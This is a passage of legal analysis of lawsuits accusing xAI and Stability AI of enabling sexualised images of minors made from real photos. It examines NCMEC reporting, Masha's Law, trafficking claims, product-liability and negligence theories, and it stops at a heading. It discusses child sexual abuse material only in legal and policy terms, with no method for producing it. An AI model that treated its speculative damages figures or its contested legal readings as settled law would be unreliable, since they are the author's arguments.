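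Fernández (2026), xAI's head of government affairs for the Americas, replied that in late 2025 NCMEC told the company its reports lacked useful details. xAI then resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by January 10, 2026, and rebuilt its software so that "every report submitted in 2026 contains the enhanced dataset". This statement seems to contradict the plaintiffs' account of a February report with no IP address.

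Given Fernández's wording, both claims could be true. Fernández defined the enhanced dataset as names, email addresses and phone numbers "where available", then said that xAI "has also enhanced its reports to include IP addresses and session data", without saying when that began or whether it applied to every report. In an August update, NCMEC credited xAI with including location information in "the majority of reports", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), so some reports still lacked it months later.

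Fernández's letter raises a different problem for the plaintiffs. If every report in 2026 included a name, email address or phone number where xAI had one, the report about Jane Doe 4 may have given police another way to find the stepfather. A false name and a throwaway email address would have been little help. But if the report contained a working phone number, the plaintiffs will have to explain why the inquiry stalled.

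The August update also says that xAI now sends a "registration or login IP address", which may differ from the address the person was using when Grok made an image. If someone opened an account at work and used it at home, the registration address could lead investigators to the wrong building. In a case like Jane Doe 4's, the IP address and time of the session in which the user made the images are more useful.

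### Where the 90% figure comes from

To show that her case was part of a pattern, Lieff Cabraser wrote that by early 2026 NCMEC had found 90% of xAI's reports "not actionable by law enforcement" because xAI "declined to include" user information. The figure comes from a letter NCMEC sent Grassley on March 16, 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarised the letter in April. xAI made over 135,000 reports in 2025, and more than 90%, or at least 121,000, were "originally deemed inactionable due to limited user information".

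The lawyers left out the word "originally". According to the same summary, xAI later resubmitted all its past reports with fuller user information, including locations. NCMEC also told the committee that xAI's reporting had improved, though xAI could do more. The word "declined" is also the lawyers' own, and it suggests that xAI refused to give the information, when it may have built a poor reporting system and neglected it.

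Fernández wrote that xAI "promptly arranged a live meeting" after hearing from NCMEC. But according to the committee, NCMEC met xAI's staff at xAI's headquarters and was then "forced to escalate" the matter to X Corp., the affiliated company that runs X, before anything changed. Resubmitting a report months late has limited value, because by then an internet provider may have deleted its record of who was using the address, and a suspect has had more time to harm children.

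The committee and xAI also differ on why the company acted. In August the committee listed the resubmitted reports among the changes that followed Grassley's oversight. But Fernández dates that work to January 10, before Grassley first wrote to NCMEC in March. If the date is right, it supports xAI's claim that it acted on NCMEC's feedback. It would also help the plaintiffs, because it would mean that xAI knew before February that police could not use reports without these details, and had already changed its system to provide at least some of them. The 90% figure may help the plaintiffs more as evidence of that warning than as a description of xAI's reporting in 2026.

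### How xAI compares with other companies

NCMEC criticised all eight companies in its March letter, for different reasons. The table draws on the committee's summaries from April and August.

| Company | Reports in 2025 | Main problem NCMEC described | Change by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 11 million | Quality problems in nearly 1.2 million reports on enticement and trafficking | More context for police, fewer duplicates |
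| TikTok | Over 3.6 million | Routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation | Far fewer irrelevant reports |
| Amazon AI Services | Over 1.1 million | None actionable | Staff check finds before reporting, and false alarms withdrawn |
| Snapchat | Over 752,000 | Police called over 80% of those they gave feedback on inactionable | More chat history and labels |
| Discord | Nearly 490,000 | No location or account details for people in reported chats | Account details and port numbers |
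| xAI | Over 135,000 | More than 90% originally inactionable | IP addresses, prompts, and locations in most reports |
| Grindr | Over 111,000 | Only 4% included a location | Resubmitted about 7,000 reports, with some 54,000 to follow |
| Roblox | Over 65,000 | Did not identify child victims in reports on chats | Better identification of victims |

These measures differ too much to rank the companies by them. Amazon's figure looks the worst, but its reports concerned pictures it had found while checking AI training data, so there was often no user to locate. Amazon later decided that 99.6% of them were false alarms. Snapchat's 80% covers only the reports on which police gave feedback, and officers may be more likely to comment on bad reports.

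Grindr is probably the fairest comparison to xAI, since it also had users whose locations it could have reported. Its record was about as bad as xAI's and had worsened since 2024, when 35% of its reports included some location information. NCMEC described Grindr as generally unresponsive. xAI was slow, but it had apparently corrected its old reports before the Senate inquiry began. xAI was clearly among the worst reporters in 2025, though not uniquely bad.

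NCMEC's lists differ on xAI. Its annual report for 2025 lists X.AI LLC among 12 companies that made at least 100 reports and left out the information needed to establish a location in more than half of them. The nine "poor reporters" in the committee's April summary do not include xAI, although the test was almost the same. NCMEC may have counted xAI's original reports for one list and its corrected reports for the other. NCMEC also wrote in the annual report that it saw "significant reporting improvements" from xAI, Amazon and Grindr in early 2026.

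xAI's reporting also grew quickly. By April 22, 2026 it had sent over 127,000 reports for the year, nearly as many as in the whole of 2025. That could mean that its software was catching more, that users were attempting more, or both. It does make the single report about Jane Doe 4 look stranger. If the 28,255 users whose reports xAI resubmitted account for all its reports from 2025, it had sent nearly five per user on average, against one for the stepfather.

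### Proposals to make the details mandatory

The main proposal is the STOP CSAM Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in May 2025. It would require companies to report within 60 days and to include details they may now leave out. Coffren told the Senate that the bill would also let victims sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promote these crimes or help others commit them. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June 2025, as it had an earlier version in the previous Congress, but the full Senate had not voted on it when Coffren testified that December. In March 2026 Shehan again asked Congress to pass it, so that police would get information about the identity and location of child victims.

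Opponents have focused on the bill's provisions on lawsuits, which they fear would push platforms to remove lawful speech and weaken encryption. Requiring an IP address is much easier to justify, since a hosted service like Grok normally has one for every request. NCMEC said in its August update that all eight companies had significantly improved their reports without a new law, which companies might cite as a reason not to pass one. But that improvement took a Senate inquiry that named the eight, and just over 300 companies sent reports in 2025. Passing the bill now would probably not help Jane Doe 4, because courts generally don't apply new duties to a company's past conduct.

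## The federal claims: child pornography and profiting from trafficking

Because the reporting statute gives victims no express right to sue, the plaintiffs base their federal claims on Masha's Law and the Trafficking Victims Protection Act. In March, Lieff Cabraser filed 13 claims against xAI. Three accused xAI under Masha's Law of producing, distributing and possessing child pornography, and a fourth accused it of benefiting from sex trafficking. The other nine were based on state law.

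The July complaint still relies on both federal laws, according to Lieff Cabraser's announcement, and Michigan Public's account suggests that the lawyers now bring both kinds of claim against Stability AI too. Neither account matches each count to a defendant or confirms that the lawyers kept all three child-pornography counts. These omissions matter because the March counts depend on files that passed through xAI's servers, and Stability AI's servers may never have held the Tennessee images.

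### Who can sue under Masha's Law

Congress created this right to sue in 1986 and raised the minimum award from $50,000 to $150,000 in 2006. The current version is 18 U.S.C. § 2255, printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Title 18*. A plaintiff has to show that

- someone committed one of the federal crimes on a list,
- she was a victim of it "while a minor", and
- she suffered personal injury as a result.

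The section requires only a violation, so the plaintiffs can sue even if xAI is never charged or convicted. They have to prove the crime only to the civil standard, as more likely than not. Since September 2022 there has been no time limit for suing, which helps people who learn of the images years later.

The nearest precedent on injury from altered images is *Doe v. Boland* (2012), which Lieff Cabraser cited in March. Dean Boland, a lawyer, turned innocent stock photos of two girls into sexual images, which he used as exhibits when testifying for defendants in child-pornography prosecutions. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, upheld an award of $150,000 to each girl. The decision supports the plaintiffs' argument that a morphed image injures the child in it, but it doesn't help them show what xAI knew, because Boland made the images himself.

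Section 2255 requires the plaintiff to have been a victim "while a minor", which is a particular problem for Jane Doe 4. She was about 11 in the photo but an adult when her stepfather allegedly gave it to Grok. The use of her childhood photo makes her an "identifiable minor" under § 2256, so the images of her can be child pornography. But xAI can argue that she doesn't qualify under § 2255 because nobody used Grok to commit a crime against her until she was in her 20s. Congress amended § 2255 to allow for injury in adulthood but did not add similar wording about the crime.

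Her best reply is that the condition describes the child in the picture. Before 2006, only a "minor who is" a victim could sue. Congress changed this to a person who "while a minor, was" one, apparently so that people could still sue after they grew up. It would be odd if that change barred a woman from suing when her childhood photo was used to commit the crime. Still, xAI's reading of the words is more natural.

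Jane Doe 4's fallback is § 2252A(f), also in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Title 18*, which allows "any person aggrieved" by these crimes to sue, regardless of age. A court can award compensation, punitive damages, legal fees and an injunction, but the subsection sets no fixed sum, so she would have to prove her losses. In March, before she joined the case, the lawyers cited this subsection only in their requests for damages.

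### The three crimes and the pictures they cover

The federal definition of child pornography has three branches. The first covers pictures made with a real child engaging in sexually explicit conduct, and the second covers computer images that an ordinary viewer could not tell apart from such pictures. The third covers morphed images, which someone has "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in such conduct. The person must be recognisable by her face or another feature, but nobody has to prove her identity.

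The definition of sexually explicit conduct covers certain acts and the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area, whether actual or simulated, so nudity alone is not enough. In March, Lieff Cabraser relied on the second part, arguing that the poses in the Tennessee images were unnatural for the settings and that the alterations had only a sexual purpose. Its lawyers did not count one partly nude image of Jane Doe 1 as CSAM. Courts often decide whether a picture is lascivious using a list of factors from *United States v. Dost*, a 1986 decision by a federal trial court in San Diego, so the companies could contest some of the Tennessee images one by one. They would have much less room to dispute the images of Jane Doe 4, as Michigan Public describes them.

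The three crimes in the March complaint all come from § 2252A(a), and they fit the two companies very differently:

| Crime | What the defendant must have done | xAI, as alleged | Stability AI, as alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing or distributing a morphed image, (a)(7) | Knowingly produced it with intent to distribute, or distributed it | Grok made the file on xAI's servers and returned it to the user | Someone else ran the model |
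| Distributing child pornography, (a)(2) | Knowingly distributed the file | xAI's servers sent it over the internet | The company released the model, not the file |
| Possessing child pornography, (a)(5)(B) | Knowingly possessed the file | xAI's servers held it, at least for a time | Its servers probably never held it |

### Applying them to xAI's servers

The federal case against xAI is strongest on the physical acts these crimes require. "Producing" includes manufacturing and publishing, and Grok allegedly generated each file from start to finish on xAI's computers. A "visual depiction" includes stored data that software can turn into a picture, as well as transmitted data, even if nobody saves it permanently. So xAI would gain little by showing that its servers deleted each picture soon after sending it.

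xAI's obvious reply is that the user made the image and Grok was the tool. The company has acted on that view. In July 2026 it sued a user over CSAM made with Grok, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). But blaming the user doesn't clear the company, because two people can produce the same picture. A man who orders an illegal photograph and the studio that takes it may both be guilty, provided the studio knows what it is doing.

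The production crime also requires an intent to distribute. Lieff Cabraser wrote that xAI meant to send the picture "to the requesting customer". xAI could argue that returning a file to the one person who asked for it is not distribution in the ordinary sense, but courts have read the word broadly. In *United States v. Shaffer* (2007), a case about a file-sharing program, Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, compared the defendant to the owner of a self-service petrol station, who distributes petrol without standing at the pump. The Ninth Circuit followed that approach in *United States v. Budziak* (2012). Automation is no defence under these decisions, but the defendants in both cases knew what was in their shared folders.

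The possession count depends partly on how long xAI kept the images and what it did with them. A separate proposed class action alleges that xAI uses Grok's outputs, including CSAM, to train the chatbot, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If the plaintiff proves this, xAI could hardly describe the files as data passing briefly through its machines, though it still wouldn't show that any employee had looked at them.

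Section 2252A has a defence for someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them without letting anyone else see them. It probably can't help xAI, because the stepfather's alleged 7,000 images are far over the limit and Grok had already sent the files to the user.

### Why they fit Stability AI badly

A company that releases model weights has not produced, sent or stored the pictures that strangers later make with them. Unless the Tennessee app used one of Stability AI's own online services, the plaintiffs would need another way to connect the company to a crime against them, and every possible way has a serious weakness.

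Masha's Law lets a person sue over a crime of which she was a victim. The five plaintiffs could point to the pictures that Stability AI downloaded for training, because possessing them may have been a crime if some were CSAM and the company knew it. But the victims of that crime would be the children in those pictures, and nobody alleges that the plaintiffs were among them.

The plaintiffs could argue instead that Stability AI helped the suspect or the app's developer commit the crime. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2, anyone who aids a federal crime is punishable as if they had committed it. It is less certain that this rule applies to a civil claim under § 2255. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to assume that a law allowing people to sue a wrongdoer also allows them to sue whoever helped. The plaintiffs can answer that § 2255 covers victims of a "violation" and doesn't specify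 who must pay. Even then, they would have to show that Stability AI meant to help bring about the crime, and it may not have known about the app.

A more inventive argument would be that a trained model is itself a visual depiction, since the definition covers data "capable of conversion into a visual image". But a model can produce almost any picture, and the girls' likenesses came from photos that the suspect supplied. A judge who accepted this argument would risk treating every image generator as contraband, including those that have never produced anything illegal.

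### Whether xAI must know about the particular image

The definition of each of the three crimes begins with the word "knowingly". In law, a company's knowledge comes through the people who work for it, and Grok cannot know anything. Normally, no employee sees a picture before Grok returns it. The Masha's Law counts may therefore depend on whether it is enough that xAI's staff knew people were using Grok to make CSAM.

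The best precedent for xAI is *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), which involved a man who sold films featuring an underage performer. The Supreme Court was interpreting § 2252, a neighbouring section with similar wording, and held that a defendant must know both that the material is sexually explicit and that it shows a minor. On that reading, the defendant must know about the material itself, and an xAI engineer who has never seen a picture of Jane Doe 5 doesn't know her age or what the picture shows.

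xAI can also rely on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued Twitter, Google and Facebook, which knew that the group used their services. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this was not enough to make the companies responsible for helping with the attack. The case concerned a terrorism statute and liability for aiding others, so it is not directly on point. The same caution about general knowledge would make sense here, though. Meta plainly knows from its own CyberTipline reports that people use its services to share CSAM. If that were knowing distribution, Meta would be committing a crime with a minimum sentence of five years every day, however carefully it reported what it found.

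The plaintiffs can answer that Meta mostly carries files that other people made, while xAI makes the files. If a factory owner knows that one in every thousand packages leaving the building contains an illegal drug and keeps the line running, not knowing which packages is a poor excuse. Criminal law often treats someone as acting knowingly if he is practically certain what his conduct will cause, even if he doesn't know whom it will harm. This is the plaintiffs' best argument, and neither the Supreme Court nor the Ninth Circuit has rejected it in a case about an image generator. But *X-Citement Video* ties knowledge to the particular material, and xAI's rate of abusive images, whatever it was, describes only Grok's output as a whole.

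Courts also treat a person as knowing a fact if he deliberately avoided learning it. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case whose test courts now use more widely, he must have believed that the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps not to confirm it. The plaintiffs can cite xAI's thin safety staff, its instruction that Grok should assume good intent, and the September 2025 press report that its workers had come across AI-generated CSAM. The report is the most useful, because it suggests that staff knew what Grok was producing months before the alleged images of Jane Doe 4 came to light. But failing to check is usually carelessness or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said that neither is enough. An email in which a manager told staff to stop reviewing flagged pictures would be much better evidence.

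General knowledge alone will probably not be enough for the three child-pornography counts, so the plaintiffs need to tie someone at xAI to particular images. Jane Doe 4 has the most realistic chance of doing this. If an employee opened the stepfather's account before sending the February report and saw the earlier pictures, xAI knew from then on that it possessed them. Its continued storage of them would add little to the claim, because the reporting statute requires a company to preserve what it reports. Generating more images of her would be very hard to defend, but the public accounts of the amended complaint do not state whether Grok did so after the report.

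For Jane Doe 5, there is no public sign that anyone at xAI noticed the images. The case that Stability AI knew is even weaker. In the passage CyberScoop quoted, the lawyers allege foreseeable misuse, which is a negligence argument and falls well short of showing that the company knew about an image of Jane Doe 1 on a stranger's phone.

Earlier suits against online services offer limited guidance because courts decided many of them under Section 230 without having to determine exactly what the company knew.

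### What $150,000 adds up to

A plaintiff who wins under § 2255 receives either her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs. To receive the fixed sum, she has to prove that she was injured, but not the dollar value of the injury. This helps plaintiffs in cases over morphed images, where the harm is mostly distress, fear and damage to reputation, which are hard to value.

If each victim receives one award of $150,000, the five plaintiffs would receive $750,000 in total, and a class of 1,000 would receive $150 million. If the "while a minor" condition excludes Jane Doe 4 from the fixed award, the total for the named plaintiffs falls to $600,000. The same condition could exclude many members of the proposed classes, whose membership depends on a person's age in the original photo.

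In March, Lieff Cabraser described the award in two different ways. One paragraph gave it as $150,000 "per victim". The requests for damages under all three counts then sought $150,000 "per violation". The choice makes an enormous difference:

| How a court counts | One plaintiff | Five plaintiffs | Class of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once for each victim | $150,000 | $750,000 | $150 million |
| Once for each of the three crimes against each victim | $450,000 | $2.25 million | $450 million |
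| Once for each image | $150,000 for a single image, about $1.05 billion for 7,000 | More than $1 billion | Depends on the number of images |

The statute's wording favours counting by victim. The version in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Civil remedy for personal injuries* (2010) deemed each qualifying "person" to have suffered damages of at least $150,000. In *Prewett v. Weems* (2014), the Sixth Circuit read that wording as setting one minimum for each victim, however many times the defendant had broken the law. A court in California may find that ruling persuasive but does not have to follow it.

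Congress rewrote the sentence in 2018, so the plaintiffs could argue that the old decision no longer applies. A victim may now recover her actual damages "or liquidated damages in the amount of $150,000", meaning a sum that the law sets in advance. But the new sentence still attaches one amount to each person, as an alternative to all her actual losses. Multiplying that amount by the number of files would be strange, because her actual losses would not multiply with them.

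The plaintiffs' best argument for counting by violation is that the other method is unfair, since xAI would owe the same fixed sum for 7,000 images as for one. But the statute already addresses this by letting a victim with greater losses claim those instead and allowing the court to add punitive damages. A billion-dollar award to one person would also invite a constitutional challenge. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a case about unwanted phone calls, the Ninth Circuit said that a huge total of fixed damages can violate due process even when each separate sum is lawful.

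The lawyers also asked for the sum "against each Defendant" in two of the counts. The only defendants in March were X.AI Corp. and its subsidiary X.AI LLC, so this could have doubled the award for what is in practice one company's conduct. With Stability AI in the case, someone whose photo went through both companies' models would have a better case for two awards, since each would be for different images.

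### Whether trading altered images is sex trafficking

The fourth federal count uses 18 U.S.C. § 1595, which lets a trafficking victim sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a trafficking venture. Section 1591 defines the underlying crime, which for a minor generally consists of recruiting, enticing, obtaining or otherwise dealing in a person, knowing or recklessly disregarding that she is under 18 and that someone will cause her to engage in a commercial sex act. A commercial sex act is any sex act for which someone gives or receives anything of value.

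Value is the easier of the two requirements to meet, because the Tennessee suspect and the stepfather both allegedly traded the images they made. Courts read "anything of value" to include more than money, so a file that a collector wants would probably count.

The requirement of a sex act is a much bigger obstacle. Jane Doe 1 went to a homecoming dance and posed for a photo. Nobody caused her to engage in any sex act, and the fake images show things she never did. In March, Lieff Cabraser dealt with this by defining the commercial sex acts as "the production, possession, and distribution of CSAM", but possessing a file, though a crime, isn't a sex act in any ordinary sense.

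Congress limited the definition of sexually explicit conduct in § 2256, which includes simulated conduct, to chapter 110 of the criminal code. The lawyers might try to borrow that definition for the trafficking claim, but trafficking is in chapter 77. The difference also makes sense, because trafficking laws address what someone makes a person do, while the rules on morphed images address the use of a person's likeness.

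Filming a real sex act can be part of trafficking. Federal prosecutors in San Diego won sex-trafficking convictions against operators of the website GirlsDoPorn, who had tricked and pressured women into having sex on camera. Some of the minors in the material the Tennessee suspect allegedly received may have a similar claim against someone. But they are not the plaintiffs, and § 1595 gives the right to sue to the victim of the trafficking. Unless a judge accepts an unusually broad meaning of "sex act", this count fails regardless of what xAI knew.

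### Taking part in a venture, and *Does v. Reddit*

If the plaintiffs get past that obstacle, they must identify a venture and show that each company took part in it. Section 1591 defines a venture as any group of two or more people associated in fact. The clearest candidates are the group made up of the suspect and the people he traded with on Telegram, and a similar group around the stepfather. xAI allegedly contributed earlier, when its software made the pictures. Nobody alleges that xAI ran the Telegram groups or received a share of what the members exchanged.

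The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, interpreted participation broadly in *G.G. v. Salesforce* (2023). Salesforce had sold business software to Backpage, a website notorious for sex-trafficking advertisements, and had allegedly given it tailored advice as it grew. The court let a trafficking victim's claim proceed, although Salesforce had never dealt with her and may not have known she existed. The March theory about the unnamed app resembles this case, since the lawyers accused xAI of knowingly selling access to a middleman. But Salesforce allegedly worked closely with one notorious customer, whereas the stepfather was one user among millions and Stability AI offered its weights to anyone.

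The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Does v. Reddit* (2022) is the most important decision for a case in California because it binds the trial court. Victims and parents of victims sued the discussion site Reddit over sexual images of children that users had posted. They alleged that Reddit made money from advertising around such material, let people who shared it moderate forums, and was slow to remove it after complaints. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal.

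Section 230 usually protects websites from suits over users' posts, but Congress made an exception in 2018 for some civil trafficking claims. Under § 1595, a defendant can be liable if it "knew or should have known" that the venture was trafficking someone. The Ninth Circuit held that the exception applies only if the website's own conduct violated § 1591, which requires that it knowingly assisted, supported or facilitated the crime. A website that should have known about trafficking, but didn't knowingly take part, is therefore still protected.

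Reddit's alleged conduct did not meet that standard. The judges said the allegations suggested only that Reddit had "turned a blind eye". They also found the link between the abusive posts and Reddit's income too weak, since Reddit sold advertising on all its popular forums. In 2021 a trial judge in San Francisco had let a trafficking claim against Twitter go forward on the lower standard. The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in 2023 because of *Reddit*.

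Lieff Cabraser seems to have written the March count with both standards in mind. One paragraph alleges actual knowledge, another alleges reckless disregard, and a third alleges that xAI "knew or should have known". The allegation of actual knowledge is the least convincing. The lawyers wrote that xAI's staff knew they were facilitating a venture to recruit or obtain "Jane Does 1-3", but didn't indicate that anyone at xAI had heard of them. A judge doesn't have to accept such an unsupported statement, even on a motion to dismiss.

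If Section 230 doesn't cover pictures that Grok itself generates, the plaintiffs can use the lower test for those pictures instead of the stricter one from *Reddit*. They could then cite the public warnings about Grok to argue that xAI should have known what its users were doing. They would also have a somewhat stronger argument about financial benefit than the victims in *Reddit* had. xAI advertised a mode that could produce nudity and charged for some uses of Grok, so the plaintiffs can try to connect subscription income to sexual images. They would still have to connect that income to trafficking, since a customer who pays to make lawful pictures of imaginary adults doesn't contribute to a trafficking venture.

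A benefit to Stability AI is harder to show, because the app's developer may have used the company's models free of charge. Stability AI allegedly regained popularity by loosening its safeguards, and popularity can be valuable to a start-up looking for investors. But the plaintiffs would have to trace that value to people who traded images of children, rather than to the much larger number who wanted a better image generator.

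## The state-law claims: negligence, defective design and public nuisance

For most of the state-law claims, the plaintiffs don't have to prove that anyone at xAI or Stability AI knew about a particular image. They can win by showing that a company was careless or released a badly designed product. State law is therefore the more promising part of the case against Stability AI and a useful fallback against xAI. But it has no equivalent of the fixed $150,000 award, so each plaintiff would have to prove what her distress is worth.

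The lawyers brought nine state claims against xAI in March in *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026): strict liability for defective design, negligent design, negligent undertaking, negligence per se, negligent and intentional infliction of emotional distress, public nuisance, violation of the right of publicity, and unfair competition. Michigan Public's summary of the July complaint mentions negligence, defective design and public nuisance, so the lawyers may have dropped some of the others.

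### Is an AI model a product?

Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes, even if the maker was careful. The California Supreme Court adopted the rule in 1963, in a case about a home power tool, and courts have mostly kept it to physical goods. Someone who provides a service, such as a surgeon, is normally liable only for negligence. The plaintiffs therefore have to persuade the judge that Grok and Stable Diffusion are products.

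In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's contents as a product. The court suggested in passing that software might count as a product if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do. This helps the plaintiffs only a little, because Grok allegedly did what the user asked.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is more useful to the plaintiffs. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes role-playing chatbots, and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the product-liability claims go ahead, as Futurism reported. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned ideas in the chatbot's replies. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals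 court reviewed the ruling. A judge in California doesn't have to follow it.

xAI can answer with a case from its own courthouse. Several parents and a foundation sued TikTok and YouTube over the way they handle reports of dangerous videos. Judge Virginia DeMarchi called that process "a quintessential service", according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With Google, TikTok In Battle Over Potentially Harmful Video*. She dismissed the first complaint in February 2025 and rejected the revised version in an *Order Granting Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*. But those plaintiffs were objecting to decisions about other people's videos. The Jane Does object to a design that xAI offers to millions of users in the same form.

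Judges in the suits over social-media addiction have split on whether product-liability claims can proceed. In 2023 Carolyn Kuhl, a state judge in Los Angeles, rejected those claims but kept the negligence claims. The same year Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in the Northern District of California, went through the apps feature by feature and let some product claims proceed, including ones about age checks and parental controls. In March 2026 a jury in Kuhl's court found Meta and YouTube negligent. The Jane Does could therefore win damages for negligence over the same design even if their product-liability claims fail.

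The distinction between hosted and open-weight models also affects whether a model counts as a product. A Grok user sends a photo to xAI's servers and gets back a picture but never receives the model, which looks like a service. Stability AI distributes the same finished file to everyone, which looks more like a product, although the file consists of numbers and is often free. The product label therefore fits Stability AI better, but the evidence connecting a model to the plaintiffs' images is stronger against xAI.

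The type of injury is another obstacle. Product liability developed to deal with physical harm, and in March the lawyers described the plaintiffs' injuries as "emotional and economic". A California appeals court allowed a strict-liability claim for distress in *Kately v. Wilkinson* (1983), but the plaintiffs there had been aboard a defective boat when it killed a friend. The Jane Does would be asking the court to extend that decision.

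### California's two tests for a defective design

California gives plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect, which its Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits.

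Under the consumer-expectations test, the plaintiffs can argue that ordinary people expect a mainstream app to refuse to sexualise a photo of an 11-year-old. xAI would reply that the stepfather got what he expected, but his expectations shouldn't decide the matter because California lets injured bystanders sue. xAI has a better reply in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), which limits the test to dangers that people can judge from everyday experience. If jurors need an expert to explain classifiers and training data, they should use the risk-benefit test instead.

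The consumer-expectation test is a poor fit for the claim against Stability AI, because few consumers handle model weights and people who install a nudify app expect it to produce nudity.

In March the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that the people who made the images "used Grok as intended". They didn't need to claim this, because California also holds a product's maker responsible for misuse it could reasonably foresee. xAI can easily reply that its rules forbid CSAM.

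Under the risk-benefit test, a jury weighs how grave the danger is, how likely it is, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its users. In California, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

### Filtering the training data, weighed for each company

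One possible safer design is a model trained without sexual images. This is how it compares for Grok and for SDXL, the version of Stable Diffusion that the plaintiffs most likely mean when they accuse Stability AI of removing safeguards:

| | Grok | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of harm | High, judging by xAI's own enforcement figures | Probably high for altered versions, lower for the model as released |
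| Gravity | Severe and lasting | Severe and lasting |
| Feasibility | OpenAI reported using such a filter in 2022 | Stability AI had used one for version 2.0 |
| Cost | Retraining the image model, for an unknown sum | Modest if done before training, since LAION supplied the scores free |
| Lost usefulness | Adult nudity, perhaps less accurate bodies | Adult nudity, and users had complained about bodies |
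| How well it lasts | Users can't retrain Grok | Anyone can retrain the downloaded model |

xAI supplied some of the evidence on likelihood itself. When it sued a user in July 2026, it said it had suspended more than 52,000 accounts, according to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). The gravity of the harm is hard to contest as well. xAI is challenging a Minnesota law against AI nudification, and the judge there wrote of the "undisputed harm" from the technology, in a ruling quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026).

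A filter doesn't need to be anywhere near perfect to be worth having. The lawyers say the class against xAI includes "at least thousands" of minors. If there are 2,000, and the $150,000 in Masha's Law is used as a crude value for the harm to each, a filter that spared only one victim in ten would prevent 200 × $150,000 = $30 million of harm. It would pass the test if the cost of retraining and the value of what users lost came to less than that. Both the class size and the one in ten are guesses, and a jury wouldn't use a formula.

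xAI's strongest argument against a training filter is that it would make the product less useful. Adult nudity is lawful, some customers pay for it, and the filter would remove it for everyone. xAI could add that checks on uploaded photos would prevent most of the abuse with less loss of usefulness. Telling a jury this would be risky, because xAI would be conceding that an even better alternative existed. Almost nobody has a legitimate need to sexualise someone else's photo without consent, so a rule against it would barely affect ordinary users.

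The plaintiffs will want to cite xAI's January 2026 restrictions as proof that such limits were possible. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars them from using a later fix to show that the earlier design was defective, but they can use it to show feasibility if xAI disputes that. The rule wouldn't exclude the restrictions as evidence in claims over images that Grok made after they took effect.

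For SDXL, feasibility is barely in dispute, but the benefit is smaller because someone who wants to build a nudify app can put back some of what the filter took out. Stability AI can also point to the harmless pictures that its strict filter removed, though the plaintiffs can propose a more accurate filter in response. They could instead argue that Stability AI should have kept the weights private, which would have been far more effective. But a judge may see a closed model as a different product rather than a safer version of the same one, and much of Stable Diffusion's value to researchers and artists comes from being able to alter it.

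The comparison clearly favours the plaintiffs for Grok but only modestly for SDXL. It also assumes they have already shown that the design caused the injury, which is the harder task against Stability AI.

### Duty to people who never used the product

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused. The judge decides whether there was a duty, so a company can win on that point before a jury hears any evidence.

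Nobody alleges that the five plaintiffs used Grok or Stable Diffusion to make these images, but that alone doesn't defeat their claims. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code requires people to take ordinary care not to injure others, whether customers or strangers. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), the state's Supreme Court held that companies using asbestos owed a duty to workers' relatives, who had breathed in fibres brought home on clothing. A girl whose photo is put into Grok is hardly more remote from xAI than those relatives were from the asbestos companies.

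The most favorable precedent for xAI is *Modisette v. Apple* (2018). A driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-call app, hit a family's car and killed their five-year-old daughter. Her parents pointed out that Apple had patented a way to lock a driver's phone but hadn't used it. A California appeals court accepted that such crashes were foreseeable but found that Apple owed the family no duty of care, largely because holding phone makers responsible for distracted drivers would burden both the companies and the public. The parallel with the xAI case is that a company knew of a safeguard and didn't install it, and a user hurt a stranger.

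There are two good grounds for distinguishing the Apple case. First, Grok allegedly made the harmful images itself, whereas Apple's phone only distracted the driver. Second, locking phones for drivers may also lock out passengers, but a rule against sexualising photos of children would not stop anyone from doing something they have a right to do.

xAI can also cite *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). There the California Supreme Court said that a defendant generally has no duty to protect someone from a third person's wrongdoing unless it has a special relationship with one of them or helped create the danger. The plaintiffs would rely on the second exception. It covers xAI fairly naturally, since its servers allegedly produced the pictures. Stability AI can say that it published a general-purpose tool and that others created the danger. Whether the judge agrees may depend on how she views the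 decision to loosen the filter: as making a model more dangerous, or merely as doing less to stop criminals.

### Breach and foreseeability

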